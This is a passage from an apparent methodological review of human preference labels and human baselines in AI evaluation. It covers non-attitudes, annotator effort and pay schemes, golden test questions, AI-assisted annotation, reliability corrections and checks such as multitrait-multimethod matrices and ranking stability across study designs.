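The researchers only looked at inconsistent ratings, so the table doesn't show that most labels are non-attitudes. They also classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so all 18 greetings and similar exchanges unsurprisingly came out as non-attitudes. The greeting's ratings might also differ because PRISM showed up to four responses side by side, so the same reply could get 100 next to worse ones and 10 next to a better one.

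Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks for sorting labels more systematically: repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of the responses, and asking about the same value through different items. They take an answer that changes over time as a sign of a non-attitude, and one that changes with the wording as a sign of a constructed preference. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" would pass every check, so Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend interviews and comparisons between groups.

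Ghafouri and colleagues' argument applies less when one response is clearly better. The repeated chatbot judgments support this exception, since people changed sides less often when they had first called one response much better. The argument is mainly about judgments of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, which are also the ones that matter most for alignment.

### What panel surveys found

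The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) drew on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many gave different answers to the same policy question each time, and Converse proposed that some had a fixed opinion while the rest answered at random.

To see how he could test this, suppose 20 people in 100 have a fixed opinion and the other 80 say yes or no at random. In the second interview, 40 of the 80 will change their answer and 40 will repeat it by chance, so 60 people will look consistent. In the third interview, the 40 who changed should split evenly between yes and no, while 40 of the 60 who looked consistent should repeat their answer again. The real answers fit this kind of prediction almost perfectly on a question about leaving electric power and housing to private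 business, but less closely on other questions.

However, a population with no random answerers can produce the same numbers. Suppose everyone has a leaning, half toward yes and half toward no, and gives the answer they lean toward 72% of the time. As before, 60 people in 100 will repeat their first answer, and 40 of those 60 will repeat it again. The other 40 people, who changed their answer the second time, will split evenly between their first two answers on the third. Three yes-or-no answers per person can't distinguish a population in which 80% have no opinion from one in which everyone has a weak opinion.

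Political scientists have argued about this ever since. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* uses the same interviews to reject the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, partly because an opinion can vary without being absent. In *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, Freeder, Lenz and Turney report that researchers agree policy opinions in surveys are unstable but disagree about whether the instability is real or measurement error. Repeating an item can therefore show that an annotator's label is unstable, but not that the annotator lacks an attitude.

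Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that people hold many ideas about an issue and answer a question using the ones it brings to mind, which tend to be those that the questionnaire or recent events have made prominent. On this account, someone who changes their answer has drawn on a different set of ideas, and neither answer is their "true attitude".

Research on decisions also suggests that people may not always have stable preferences to report. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1971 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in which people sometimes chose one bet over another but bid more for the one they had rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

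Wu ran a related experiment on chatbot responses. Fifty online workers each chose between two responses 20 times and explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one the worker had chosen. The workers failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and many defended the response they had rejected.

This is good evidence that people's explanations are a poor guide to why they chose something. It is weaker evidence that the choices were arbitrary, because people may forget what they read or be reluctant to complain. Some wrote explanations that matched their original choice without reporting any swap. Wu made the swaps after people had chosen, so the 91% is not an error rate for real labels.

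### What people say they value and what they reward

Another way to look for stable preferences is to compare what people say they want with what they later reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares the two for 1,396 PRISM participants. Before any conversations, participants rated how important seven attributes were to them, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models.

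For each attribute, the researchers estimated

effect on a person's rating = average effect + match × how highly that person ranks the attribute

A positive match means people who say they care more about an attribute also reward it more. The result depended on how the researchers measured the attributes.

| How the researchers measured an attribute | Average match (rating points) |
|---|---|
| One text feature chosen for that attribute | 0.00 |
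| A combination of 12 text features, weighted to predict people's perceptions | 0.33 |
| Other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the response | 0.85 |

The single text features were often poor measures. The researchers measured "factual and informative" by counting numbers and capitalized words, and "safe" by counting cautious phrases. Neither count had much to do with how factual or safe participants found a response. Someone who values accuracy but isn't impressed by numbers and capital letters would therefore look inconsistent. Other participants' perceptions were closer to what people meant by these terms.

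Chen and colleagues note that this last measure also benefits from averaging many people's opinions, which reduces noise. It partly reflects general quality too, because models that seemed good on one attribute tended to seem good on all of them. But when the researchers removed the effect of general quality, a match of 0.29 remained, and when they paired each priority with the wrong attribute, the match disappeared. So people's stated priorities are related to the specific attributes they reward.

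The match between people's survey answers and their ratings is still weak. A typical increase in a response's length added 5.56 points to its rating, though the survey had not asked about length. But people could report that preference when they described it concretely. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

Individuals also looked erratic because participants had a median of only six conversations, too few to measure their tastes reliably. When the researchers estimated each person's tastes from half of their conversations and again from the other half, the two estimates correlated at only 0.02. The correlation was still no higher than 0.04 when they simulated people with stable differences in taste. Before calling annotators inconsistent, researchers need many ratings per person and a measure of what the annotators meant.

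### Whether an annotator's state affects the labels

An annotator's preferences might also shift with their state of mind. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that annotators under sustained stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If many annotators work under the same conditions, their labels could shift in the same direction.

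The paper shows how such a shift would survive averaging:

shift in the combined labels = share of labels given under stress × size of the shift in those labels

If annotators give 20% of labels under stress, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, that response's overall share rises by 3 points. Hiring more annotators under the same conditions wouldn't change this. If stress instead pushed people in different directions, the effects would tend to cancel.

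These figures are illustrative, and the paper contains no data from annotators. Its evidence about stress comes mainly from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material, and there is little direct evidence from people who compare chatbot responses. The proposed audit tests whether models become unusually validating when users are in distress. It would not fill this gap, because a model could behave that way if its developers wanted it to. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge, a causal test would need records of individual annotators' work and exposure, or an experiment that changes their conditions.

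### When averaging recovers a usable signal

People usually argue that unstable answers don't matter if developers average enough of them. Two examples from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, show when averaging works. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of prompts they considered rewordings of the same request.

| Request | People whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points | Average for each wording |
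|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 22% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

Individuals' judgments were about equally unstable on both requests. Their differences canceled out on the first request, but on the second, people generally judged one wording more harmful, and a larger sample would only measure that gap more precisely.

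Non-attitudes can cause the same problem. Suppose 40% of annotators have a view about two responses, and 80% of those prefer A. If the rest choose at random, A wins 62% of the votes. Averaging finds the right winner, although it understates how strongly people with a view prefer A. But if B is longer and 80% of those without a view choose it for that reason, A's share falls to

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%

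Averaging annotators' choices works only if those without a view don't share a habit that favors one response. Randomizing which response appears on the left corrects for a habit of choosing the left one, but not for a preference for longer responses.

High reliability can't rule out shared habits in how annotators answer. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had people compare ways of placing advertisements in chatbot responses, then repeatedly split the data into random halves. Overall preferences in the two halves agreed almost perfectly (reliability of about 0.97), but both halves came from the same question and interface.

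Better evidence comes from what people chose later. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. Participants chose the opening response from a model trained on everyone's old ratings as their favorite 28.5% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the same model without that training. The old ratings therefore contained information that lasted. But the trained model also wrote longer responses, and much of its advantage disappeared when Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, so part of what it had learned from the pooled ratings was a general preference for longer answers.

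Ghafouri and colleagues also argue against simple averaging because inconsistent annotators lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. They report that filtering by consistency reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. That figure appears to combine 17 reversals from keeping only the consistent half with 11 from keeping only the inconsistent half, so removing inconsistent annotators alone would reverse the verdict on about 11% of prompts.

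Their measure of inconsistency is also questionable because it depends on how much a person's ratings vary across prompts on the same theme. Someone who rates a mild prompt 10 and a dangerous one 95 would look less consistent than someone who rates both 95. Filtering could therefore remove people who draw careful distinctions. The researchers leave open whether it would improve reward models.

### When a constructed preference deserves weight

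Even a preference that someone forms on the spot can be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that if an annotator would choose A over B in 75% of contexts, developers can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. But to estimate that percentage, developers need answers from a range of contexts that resemble those in which people will use the model.

It also matters why a person's answer changes. The annotator who rated the Kanye West answer 87 and 54 may have been thinking of its balance the first time and its evasiveness the second. The annotator might stand by both reasons, so an average of the two ratings is a fair summary. An average is harder to defend if a rating changed because one prompt mentioned "boron control systems" and another "boron levels", as in the reactor example.

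People can have real moral values and still make unstable choices. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports experiments in which people decided which patient should receive a kidney, answering the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, they changed their answers about 10–18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision difficult or took longer over it. This pattern fits people weighing competing reasons better than people with no opinion. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) likewise separates preferences between actions from the values behind them, so someone can be firmly committed to equality and still waver between two patients.

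Ghafouri and colleagues point out that in most RLHF datasets, the same person rarely judges the same response twice, so a developer usually can't tell a firm preference from one that would have changed the next day.

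## How pay, effort and knowing the purpose change annotators' answers

If an annotator would have given a different preference label the next day, they may have no firm opinion, or they may not have read the responses. Pay gives annotators reasons to be more or less careful, much as the prizes in ClickMe and the per-task pay for VQA-HAT gave people reasons to hurry. Annotators may also answer differently because they know an AI will learn from their answers, and some ask an AI to answer for them.

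### What each kind of pay rewards

Flat pay per item rewards speed unless the company can detect careless work and refuse to pay for it. At 10 cents per comparison, an annotator who spends a minute reading both responses earns $6 an hour, while one who skims them in 15 seconds earns $24.

The company could add a bonus for agreeing with other annotators. Careful reading may help people earn it, but so does guessing what the majority will say. Suppose an annotator prefers response A and expects 70% of the others to choose B. She then expects a 30% chance of matching a randomly chosen annotator if she reports A and a 70% chance if she reports B. If everyone reasons this way, a 70–30 split becomes unanimous support for B. The labels then look more reliable only because the minority has stopped reporting its view. Schemes that reward people for predicting others' answers try to avoid this by asking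 for the prediction separately from the annotator's own answer.

A bonus for correct answers to questions with known answers encourages annotators to read every question carefully, as long as they can't tell which ones count toward it. Annotators who can identify those questions have a financial incentive to read only those.

### How low effort weakens a preference

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who considers some comparisons carefully and picks at random in the rest. Random picks don't require bad intentions, since tired annotators and those who lack expertise may guess too. If effort is the share of comparisons the annotator considers carefully, then

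share choosing A = effort × true share preferring A + (1 − effort) / 2

If 80% of people prefer A and effort is 0.5, the share choosing A is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. A reward model estimates the difference in reward from the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's share to B's. The estimate falls from 1.39 at full effort to 0.62.

| True share preferring A | Share choosing A at half effort | True difference in reward | Inferred difference |
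|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 65% | 1.39 | 0.62 |
| 99% | 74.5% | 4.60 | 1.07 |

Random picks weaken measured preferences most when those preferences are strong. If annotators pick at random half the time, a response that 99% of careful readers would reject gets a lower rejection rate than one that 80% would reject when annotators judge every item carefully.

Uneven effort can also make the weaker of two preferences look stronger. Suppose annotators read every short response but only half of the long ones. A 70% preference between two short responses then produces an inferred difference of 0.85, while an 80% preference between two long ones produces only 0.62.

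It is impossible to tell from the labels alone how much effort annotators made. A 65–35 split could come from attentive annotators who are divided that way, or from annotators whose true split is 80–20 but who pick at random half the time. Liu and colleagues cite reports that more than 20% of labels are noisy in many preference datasets. If random picking caused a 20% error rate, annotators would be picking at random 40% of the time (60% effort), because half of random picks are right by luck. But some of that noise is probably honest disagreement.

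The model also leaves out annotators who save effort by following a rule, such as picking the longer response. Their choices don't cancel out as random picks do.

### Estimating effort when people can disagree

To estimate an annotator's effort, companies commonly have an expert relabel some of the same comparisons. In the model, the chance that the two agree is

agreement = 1/2 + 2 × effort × (annotator's rate − 1/2) × (expert's rate − 1/2)

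where each rate is how often that person chooses A when paying attention.

Liu and colleagues propose self-consistency monitoring instead, which gives annotators some comparisons twice and checks whether their answers match. If careful annotators always repeat their answers,

agreement with oneself = 1/2 + effort / 2

The table applies both checks to five invented annotators and an expert who chooses A 80% of the time.

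| Annotator | Agreement with expert | Agreement on repeats | Effort estimated from repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, settled views, chooses A 80% of the time | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| The same annotator at half effort | 59% | 75% | 50% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Careful, settled views, chooses A 20% of the time | 32% | 100% | 100% |
| Careful, but decides afresh each time, with an 80% chance of choosing A | 68% | 68% | 36% |

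The expert check scores a careful annotator with unusual views below someone who picks at random. An expert must also check many labels to separate careful annotators from less careful ones with reasonable accuracy. Liu and colleagues calculated that this would take 100 to 500 labels per annotator on three preference datasets where many comparisons are close, even under optimistic assumptions. They point out that a company that could afford this could have the experts label the data instead.

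Repeating comparisons is fair to the annotator with unusual views, but it makes wavering look like carelessness. Fully careful people like the annotator in the last row could produce the 68% match between chatbot judgments made three days apart.

Liu and colleagues' full formula allows for careful annotators who change their answers. But to use it, a company has to know how often they do so, and repeated questions can't separate these changes from low effort. In their main simulations of bonus schemes, the researchers assume that careful annotators change only 1% of their answers. Self-consistency generally did better than expert checks in these simulations, especially when most comparisons were close, and the researchers report that the pattern held for other rates of change. But careful people are most likely to change their answers when comparisons are close. If they do so as often as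 the annotator in the last row, repeated questions reveal no more about effort than checks against an expert with the same leanings would.

An annotator who always picks the longer response would also match on every repeat without reading anything.

### Turning the estimate into a bonus

A company can pay annotators a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, such as matching on 45 of 50 repeated comparisons, or pay them in proportion to their number of matches. Liu and colleagues compared these schemes with an ideal one in which the company can observe effort directly. With four times as many repeats, the proportional scheme's shortfall from the ideal drops to about a quarter of its original size, and the threshold scheme's drops to slightly under half.

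The shortfall occurs because luck affects the estimate and annotators dislike uncertain pay, so the company has to pay them extra for the risk. Under a threshold scheme, one unlucky mismatch can cost an annotator the whole bonus. Annotators can also do just enough work to be likely to pass.

These results come from mathematics and simulations in which annotators weigh the bonus against the extra effort. They help a company compare schemes, but they aren't evidence that a bonus makes real annotators more careful.

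### Hidden test questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested a bonus with real annotators. Golden questions are test items with known answers that researchers hide among the ordinary ones. The team argues that each one needs a clear answer, so that a wrong response suggests carelessness, and must look like the other items, so that people treat it the same way. The team recommends using between a few tens and a hundred, because annotators can exploit a small set.

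To find such questions, the researchers picked the comparisons where a reward model was most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the existing label more than 90% of the time for the most confident tenth of comparisons.

They then recruited 90 people on Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, to choose the safer response in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were test questions, and participants who answered both correctly earned a bonus worth half their base pay. For 45 participants, the test questions looked like the other seven. The remaining 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response.

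| Type of test question | Accuracy on other questions: passed the test | Accuracy on other questions: failed the test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both types of question identified people who did worse on the other seven. The gap was four points larger for the disguised questions, but with so few participants and questions, chance could explain the difference. The experiment tests whether the questions detect careless annotators, but it doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone was eligible for it.

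The seven other questions also had fairly clear answers, which let the researchers measure accuracy, but many preference comparisons don't. In one of the paper's examples of an unclear case, two similar responses summarize the history of the bed. A test question can't have a known answer if either response is a reasonable choice, so researchers have to test annotators on clearer comparisons and assume that they take equal care over the rest. But an annotator could easily read enough to reject a response that explains how to smuggle weapons, then guess between the two summaries of the bed's history.

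Choosing test questions with a reward model can also penalize unusual views, because the model learned from earlier annotators. The paper suggests having human experts make the final selection. This would remove some doubtful questions, but the experts' judgment would still be the standard.

### When people know they are training an AI

Careful annotators may still give different answers when they know what the answers are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool tested this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023) with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

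Participants on Prolific responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half supposedly from an AI and half from other people. The proposals offered them between $1 and $6. The researchers picked one round at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it, so rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents.

In the first experiment, the researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told a control group of 103 nothing about training. The first group rejected more unfair offers ($3 or less). We estimate from the published test statistics that the groups' acceptance rates for these offers differed by a modest 0.4 or so standard deviations.

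These participants might have wanted a more generous partner later, so in the second experiment the researchers told some participants that only other people would meet the AI. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and about as many as participants who expected to meet the AI themselves. Both groups differed from the control group by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, more than in the first experiment.

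Participants who were training an AI also saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder, while the control group did not. Some of the shift may therefore come from feeling watched.

The change also lasted. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report five experiments with the same game in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. People who had trained an AI kept up the changed behavior when they played again, even though they knew their choices would no longer train one. The researchers conclude that the behavior had become a habit, although people may also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices.

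It's less clear what people were trying to achieve. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says that participants may not have been thinking about the AI's future behavior at all, and that the task may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) examined this by having people train an AI that would respond to proposals. Participants would have earned more immediately by accepting unfair offers, and those who were going to make proposals to the AI could also have profited from teaching it to accept low offers. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers see this as a sign of intuition, but someone who cares more about fairness than about a few cents could make the same choice after careful thought.

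Mentioning AI training may not be enough to change behavior. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, let some participants choose whether to contribute to AI training and whether to read how the training would use their data. Most agreed to contribute without reading the details, and they behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the details rejected more unfair offers. Because they chose to read, they may already have cared more about fairness. Either way, the data mix two groups that behave differently.

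All these experiments use one bargaining game with very small stakes, so they can't show how much knowing the purpose changes judgments of chatbot responses. But preference annotators often know they are helping to build a chatbot, and they may reward the behavior they think an AI should have. For example, someone who prefers blunt answers might choose a cautious one because other people will use the chatbot too.

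Telling annotators the purpose of their labels may make the labels more valid if developers want to know how people think an AI should behave. But if developers claim that the labels show what people ordinarily prefer, any resulting change in the answers is a method effect.

### When participants use AI to answer

Participants can also have a chatbot do the work. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a series of surveys with 250 responses and looked for signs of AI use. The share of AI-assisted answers ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The exact rates are uncertain because the 250 responses were spread over several conditions, but the difference is large.

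AI-assisted answers make the human baseline partly a record of what AI models say. Suppose a model matches 60% of the answers people give unaided and 90% of those they get from a chatbot. If 10% of the answers come from a chatbot, the model's score is

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 90% = 63%

If 80% do, the score is 84%. The model would seem much closer to people in the second study because fewer of the answers came from people.

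Xu and Malkin tested countermeasures such as asking participants not to use AI and disabling copy and paste. These reduced AI use but didn't necessarily improve data quality, perhaps because people who would have used a chatbot gave hasty answers of their own. When the surveys were run, no participants used AI agents that operate a web browser for them. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and writing questions designed to expose AI.

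Keystrokes are most useful for detecting chatbot use when people type their answers. A preference label may take only a click, which looks the same whether the annotator read the responses or asked a chatbot which was better. The effort checks may also miss this, because a capable chatbot should do well on golden questions, which researchers choose for their clear answers, and would often make the same choice when given the same comparison again. An annotator who relied on a chatbot could earn either bonus, even though the labels would record the chatbot's preferences.

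## Checks that show whether a human baseline is valid

The task may steer all annotators toward certain answers, even when every one of them reads carefully and answers without a chatbot. Researchers can check a baseline for this and other faults, but each check needs different data, and a baseline can pass several checks and still contain a large method effect.

### Asking again and asking other people

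The simplest check is to give the same people the same items again after a delay. Changed answers are a sign of random error or unsettled views, but stable answers don't rule out a method effect, since a habit such as favoring longer responses will show up both times.

Measuring agreement between people requires at least two independent answers per item. It shows whether the baseline would look much the same with other annotators from the same pool. Mei and colleagues found that only 51% of the papers they reviewed with more than one annotator reported agreement. They don't consider agreement sufficient evidence of quality, partly because low agreement can result from unclear instructions or real differences of opinion. Agreement can also be artificially high if researchers discard contested items, as happened with HelpSteer3.

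Researchers also need to allow for agreement by chance. When Mei and colleagues tested their own coding, the coders agreed on 81% of yes-or-no questions about the papers. But Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.51. These figures imply that the coders would have agreed on about 61% of questions by chance, which is the rate expected if roughly three-quarters of all answers were the same.

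### What correcting for unreliability leaves in place

Random error in a baseline lowers its correlation with a model. Researchers can estimate the correlation without that error by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The psychologist Charles Spearman published this correction in 1904, and it is the same one used for ratings and choices.

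Suppose 50% of the variation between regions in a human attention map comes from the construct being measured, 30% from a method effect (perhaps because the study used a game that rewards players for painting small areas) and 20% from random error. A repeat of the study would reproduce everything except the random error, so the map's reliability is 0.80. A model's map that is identical every time has a reliability of 1.

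If a model follows the construct perfectly, its correlation with the human map is √0.50, or 0.71. The correction gives

0.71 / √(0.80 × 1) = 0.79

The table compares this model with two others, assuming that the construct and the method effect are unrelated.

| What the model's map follows | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation | True correlation with the construct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The construct only | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
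| The method effect only | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Both, in the same proportions as people's maps | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

The correction removes the random error but not the method effect. It even raises the score of a model unrelated to the construct. The model that copies both the construct and the method effect gets a perfect score, while the model that follows the construct perfectly gets 0.79.

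Spearman's formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) explains that in laboratory data, a mistake in preparing a sample can affect everything measured in it, which can create a correlation by itself. Measuring more samples doesn't remove this correlation. A similar correlation arises if a human map and a model's map both favor the center of the image for unrelated reasons.

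The correction can also be unstable. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to an impossible 1.72. This is partly because researchers have to estimate the reliabilities. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) gives an example with 100 people, reliabilities of 0.5 and an observed correlation of 0.6. The usual method gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.95 to 1 for the corrected correlation. Allowing for uncertainty in the reliabilities widens it to 0.84 to 1.

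### Measuring two constructs with two methods

Researchers have to change the method to detect a method effect. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait with methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. The paper proposes measuring at least two traits, or constructs, with at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table.

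Suppose two groups judge the same chatbot responses for helpfulness and accuracy. One group rates each response from 1 to 7. The other picks the better response in each pair, and the researchers count how often each response wins. In this invented table, the figures in parentheses are reliabilities.

| | Helpfulness, ratings | Accuracy, ratings | Helpfulness, choices | Accuracy, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
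| Helpfulness, ratings | (0.85) | | | |
| Accuracy, ratings | 0.70 | (0.80) | | |
| Helpfulness, choices | 0.40 | 0.25 | (0.85) | |
| Accuracy, choices | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.65 | (0.80) |

Helpfulness ratings correlate more strongly with accuracy ratings (0.70) than with helpfulness measured by choices (0.40), even though the helpfulness ratings and the choices are meant to measure the same construct. Raters may have formed a general impression of each response and based both their helpfulness and accuracy ratings on it.

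Helpfulness ratings have a correlation of only 0.30 with accuracy measured by choices, and we would expect a stronger one if helpfulness and accuracy were closely related in reality. Random error doesn't explain the gap between the correlations of 0.40 and 0.70 either, because correcting for it widens the gap, raising them to 0.47 and 0.85.

Campbell and Fiske would want the correlations for the same construct across methods, 0.40 and 0.35, to be clearly above zero. They would also want these correlations to exceed those between measures that share neither construct nor method, 0.30 and 0.25, which they narrowly do. The baseline fails because the same-construct correlations are lower than the 0.70 and 0.65 between different constructs measured by the same method. A further test, whether the constructs relate to one another in the same pattern under every method, needs at least three constructs.

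In most of the published tables Campbell and Fiske examined, the measurement method contributed more to the scores than the trait did. In a 1934 study they reanalyzed, classmates' ratings of schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The word test had a reliability of just 0.28, so a low correlation was inevitable, but after correcting for unreliability the gap is still 0.91 against 0.27.

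Some measures do pass. Psychology students' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated at 0.46 with their teammates' ratings of it, higher than the 0.37 correlation between the teammates' ratings of assertiveness and cheerfulness.

This check works only if the methods differ in whatever might distort the answers. People can favor long responses in both ratings and choices, so this preference could raise the correlation between the two without making either more valid. Low agreement is also ambiguous, because one method may be faulty or the two may measure different things. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (2026) updates Campbell and Fiske's approach by correcting for measurement error and testing each criterion statistically. It also treats differences between methods as worth studying in themselves, which suits cases such as searching a photograph versus memorizing it.

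Comparisons that use only one method per construct leave this question open. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) examines how well vision models match people's brain activity, behavior, attention maps and similarity judgments. Across the 80 models with complete scores on 69 measures, the average correlation between measures was only 0.198. The paper infers that alignment has many separate dimensions, provided that all the measures are sound. If they aren't, noise and method effects could also have lowered the correlations.

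### Trivial rules and new participants

Researchers can check a model against a null baseline without collecting new data from people, as with the corrected ClickMe scores, but the result depends on which baseline they choose. Suppose a reward model matches 70% of preference labels, and annotators pick the longer response 65% of the time. The model is 20 percentage points better than a coin toss but only 5 points better than a rule that always picks the longer response. Researchers therefore need to compare the model with rules based on the simple habits they suspect, and they can miss habits they haven't thought of. A model can also beat such a rule by learning a more complicated method effect, such as players' tendency to paint faces before bodies.

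A causal test measures whether the baseline predicts results for people who had no part in creating it. For attention maps, researchers can show new participants only the marked regions, as they did with ClickMe and VQA-HAT. For a fair test, they assign participants at random and show a comparison group an equally large area chosen another way, since seeing more of an image usually helps.

Researchers learn more about a map's marked region if they test people with that region hidden as well as with it shown alone. If people recognize a zebra 90% of the time from its face alone, and just as often when only its face is hidden, a map that marks only the face leaves out stripes that help people recognize it equally well.

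Researchers could test preference labels in a similar way, by randomly giving new users either the response that annotators called more helpful or the one they rejected, and seeing which group completes its task better. This would test a claim that the model helps people, but not a claim that people like its answers. It also wouldn't work for requests with no measurable result, such as a request for a poem.

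### Whether groups differ in opinion or in how they answer

A baseline from one group may not apply to another. To check, researchers need enough people from each group to answer the same items under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample makes clear which population the baseline represents, but its average can still hide differences between groups.

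Groups can also hold the same opinion but use the rating scale differently. Suppose one group gives responses A and B average ratings of 6 and 5, while another gives them 4 and 3. Both prefer A by one point, so a reward model that learns only from the difference would learn the same thing from each group. But A's overall average would depend on how many people came from each group. If the second group's ratings were 3 and 4, the groups would disagree about which response was better, and adjusting for how they use the scale would not remove the disagreement.

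Agreement on one pair of responses doesn't show that the groups are equivalent. One group may prefer response A because it is polite and the other because it is short, in which case they would disagree about a response that was short and rude. Researchers therefore need to compare the pattern of answers across many varied items.

Readers often can't tell which groups a published baseline represents. Mei and colleagues found that 29% of papers reported nothing about annotators' backgrounds and 65% didn't say which platform they recruited from. Among the papers that did describe their annotators, 31% used students, 50% used people they described as experts in the subject, and 13% used their own authors, who may be hoping for a particular result.

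### Whether the ranking of models survives

People usually consult a human baseline to choose a model or to judge whether a new one is better. The most useful check for them is therefore to collect the baseline under at least two defensible designs and see whether the models rank the same under each. A design is defensible if a skeptic would accept, before seeing any scores, that it measures the intended construct.

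In this invented example, researchers randomly assign each person from one pool to one of two study designs, then score the same three models against each group's answers.

| Model | Score with design 1 | Score with design 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Model C ranks last under both designs, so the conclusion that it matches people least well holds for both. The order of A and B depends on the design, because A leads B by 0.04 under one and trails it by 0.04 under the other.

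Chance could also reverse the order, so the researchers need to know how much the gap would vary if they repeated each study. If the standard error of each gap is 0.02, the standard error of the change is

√(0.02² + 0.02²) = 0.028

The change is then almost three times its standard error, and the design probably affects which model ranks higher. If each gap had a standard error of 0.04, the change would be only 1.4 times its standard error, and the researchers should report that A and B are too close to rank.

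*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that detecting a near-tie between two models typically takes hundreds of human judgments, about 300 for a 90% chance of success. The paper also compares the public voting site Chatbot Arena with MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of prompts, and finds that the size of the gaps between models depends on how the evaluation is set up. In the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed, the median study had people judge 170 samples, and none of the papers calculated in advance how many it would need.

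Even large datasets can produce fragile rankings. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing a few carefully chosen votes can change which language models rank highest. The method searches for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, so removing votes at random would usually change it less. But if so few votes decide which model ranks first, a study with a different design could easily put another model first.

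Changing how human data is collected sometimes changes which system ranks first, but not always. Ratings and choices almost always favored the same translation system, while the top saliency model on gaze data differed from the top model on mouse data.

A ranking of models that stays the same under both study designs can still be wrong if the designs share a method effect. The designs should therefore differ in whatever researchers suspect of distorting the results. If they suspect time pressure, for example, only one design should have a time limit. A stable ranking also doesn't show how closely even the best model resembles people, because all the scores could be too high.

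### Why resemblance to the model can't justify the task

If two designs give different scores and researchers choose the one in which people and the model agree more, that agreement is no longer evidence that people and the model are alike. Müller and colleagues warned against choosing this way when the drawings in their study matched the network better than gaze did.

The best result from several study designs can overstate how well a model matches people, partly because of luck. Suppose a model's true match with people is 0.40 under each of five designs, and chance typically moves each result by 0.05. On average, the best of the five results will be about 0.46. Repeating the design that produced it with new people would correct this error.

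Repeating the comparison would not help if the winning design shares a method effect with the model. For example, drawing could win every time just because outlines and the network's maps are both smooth.

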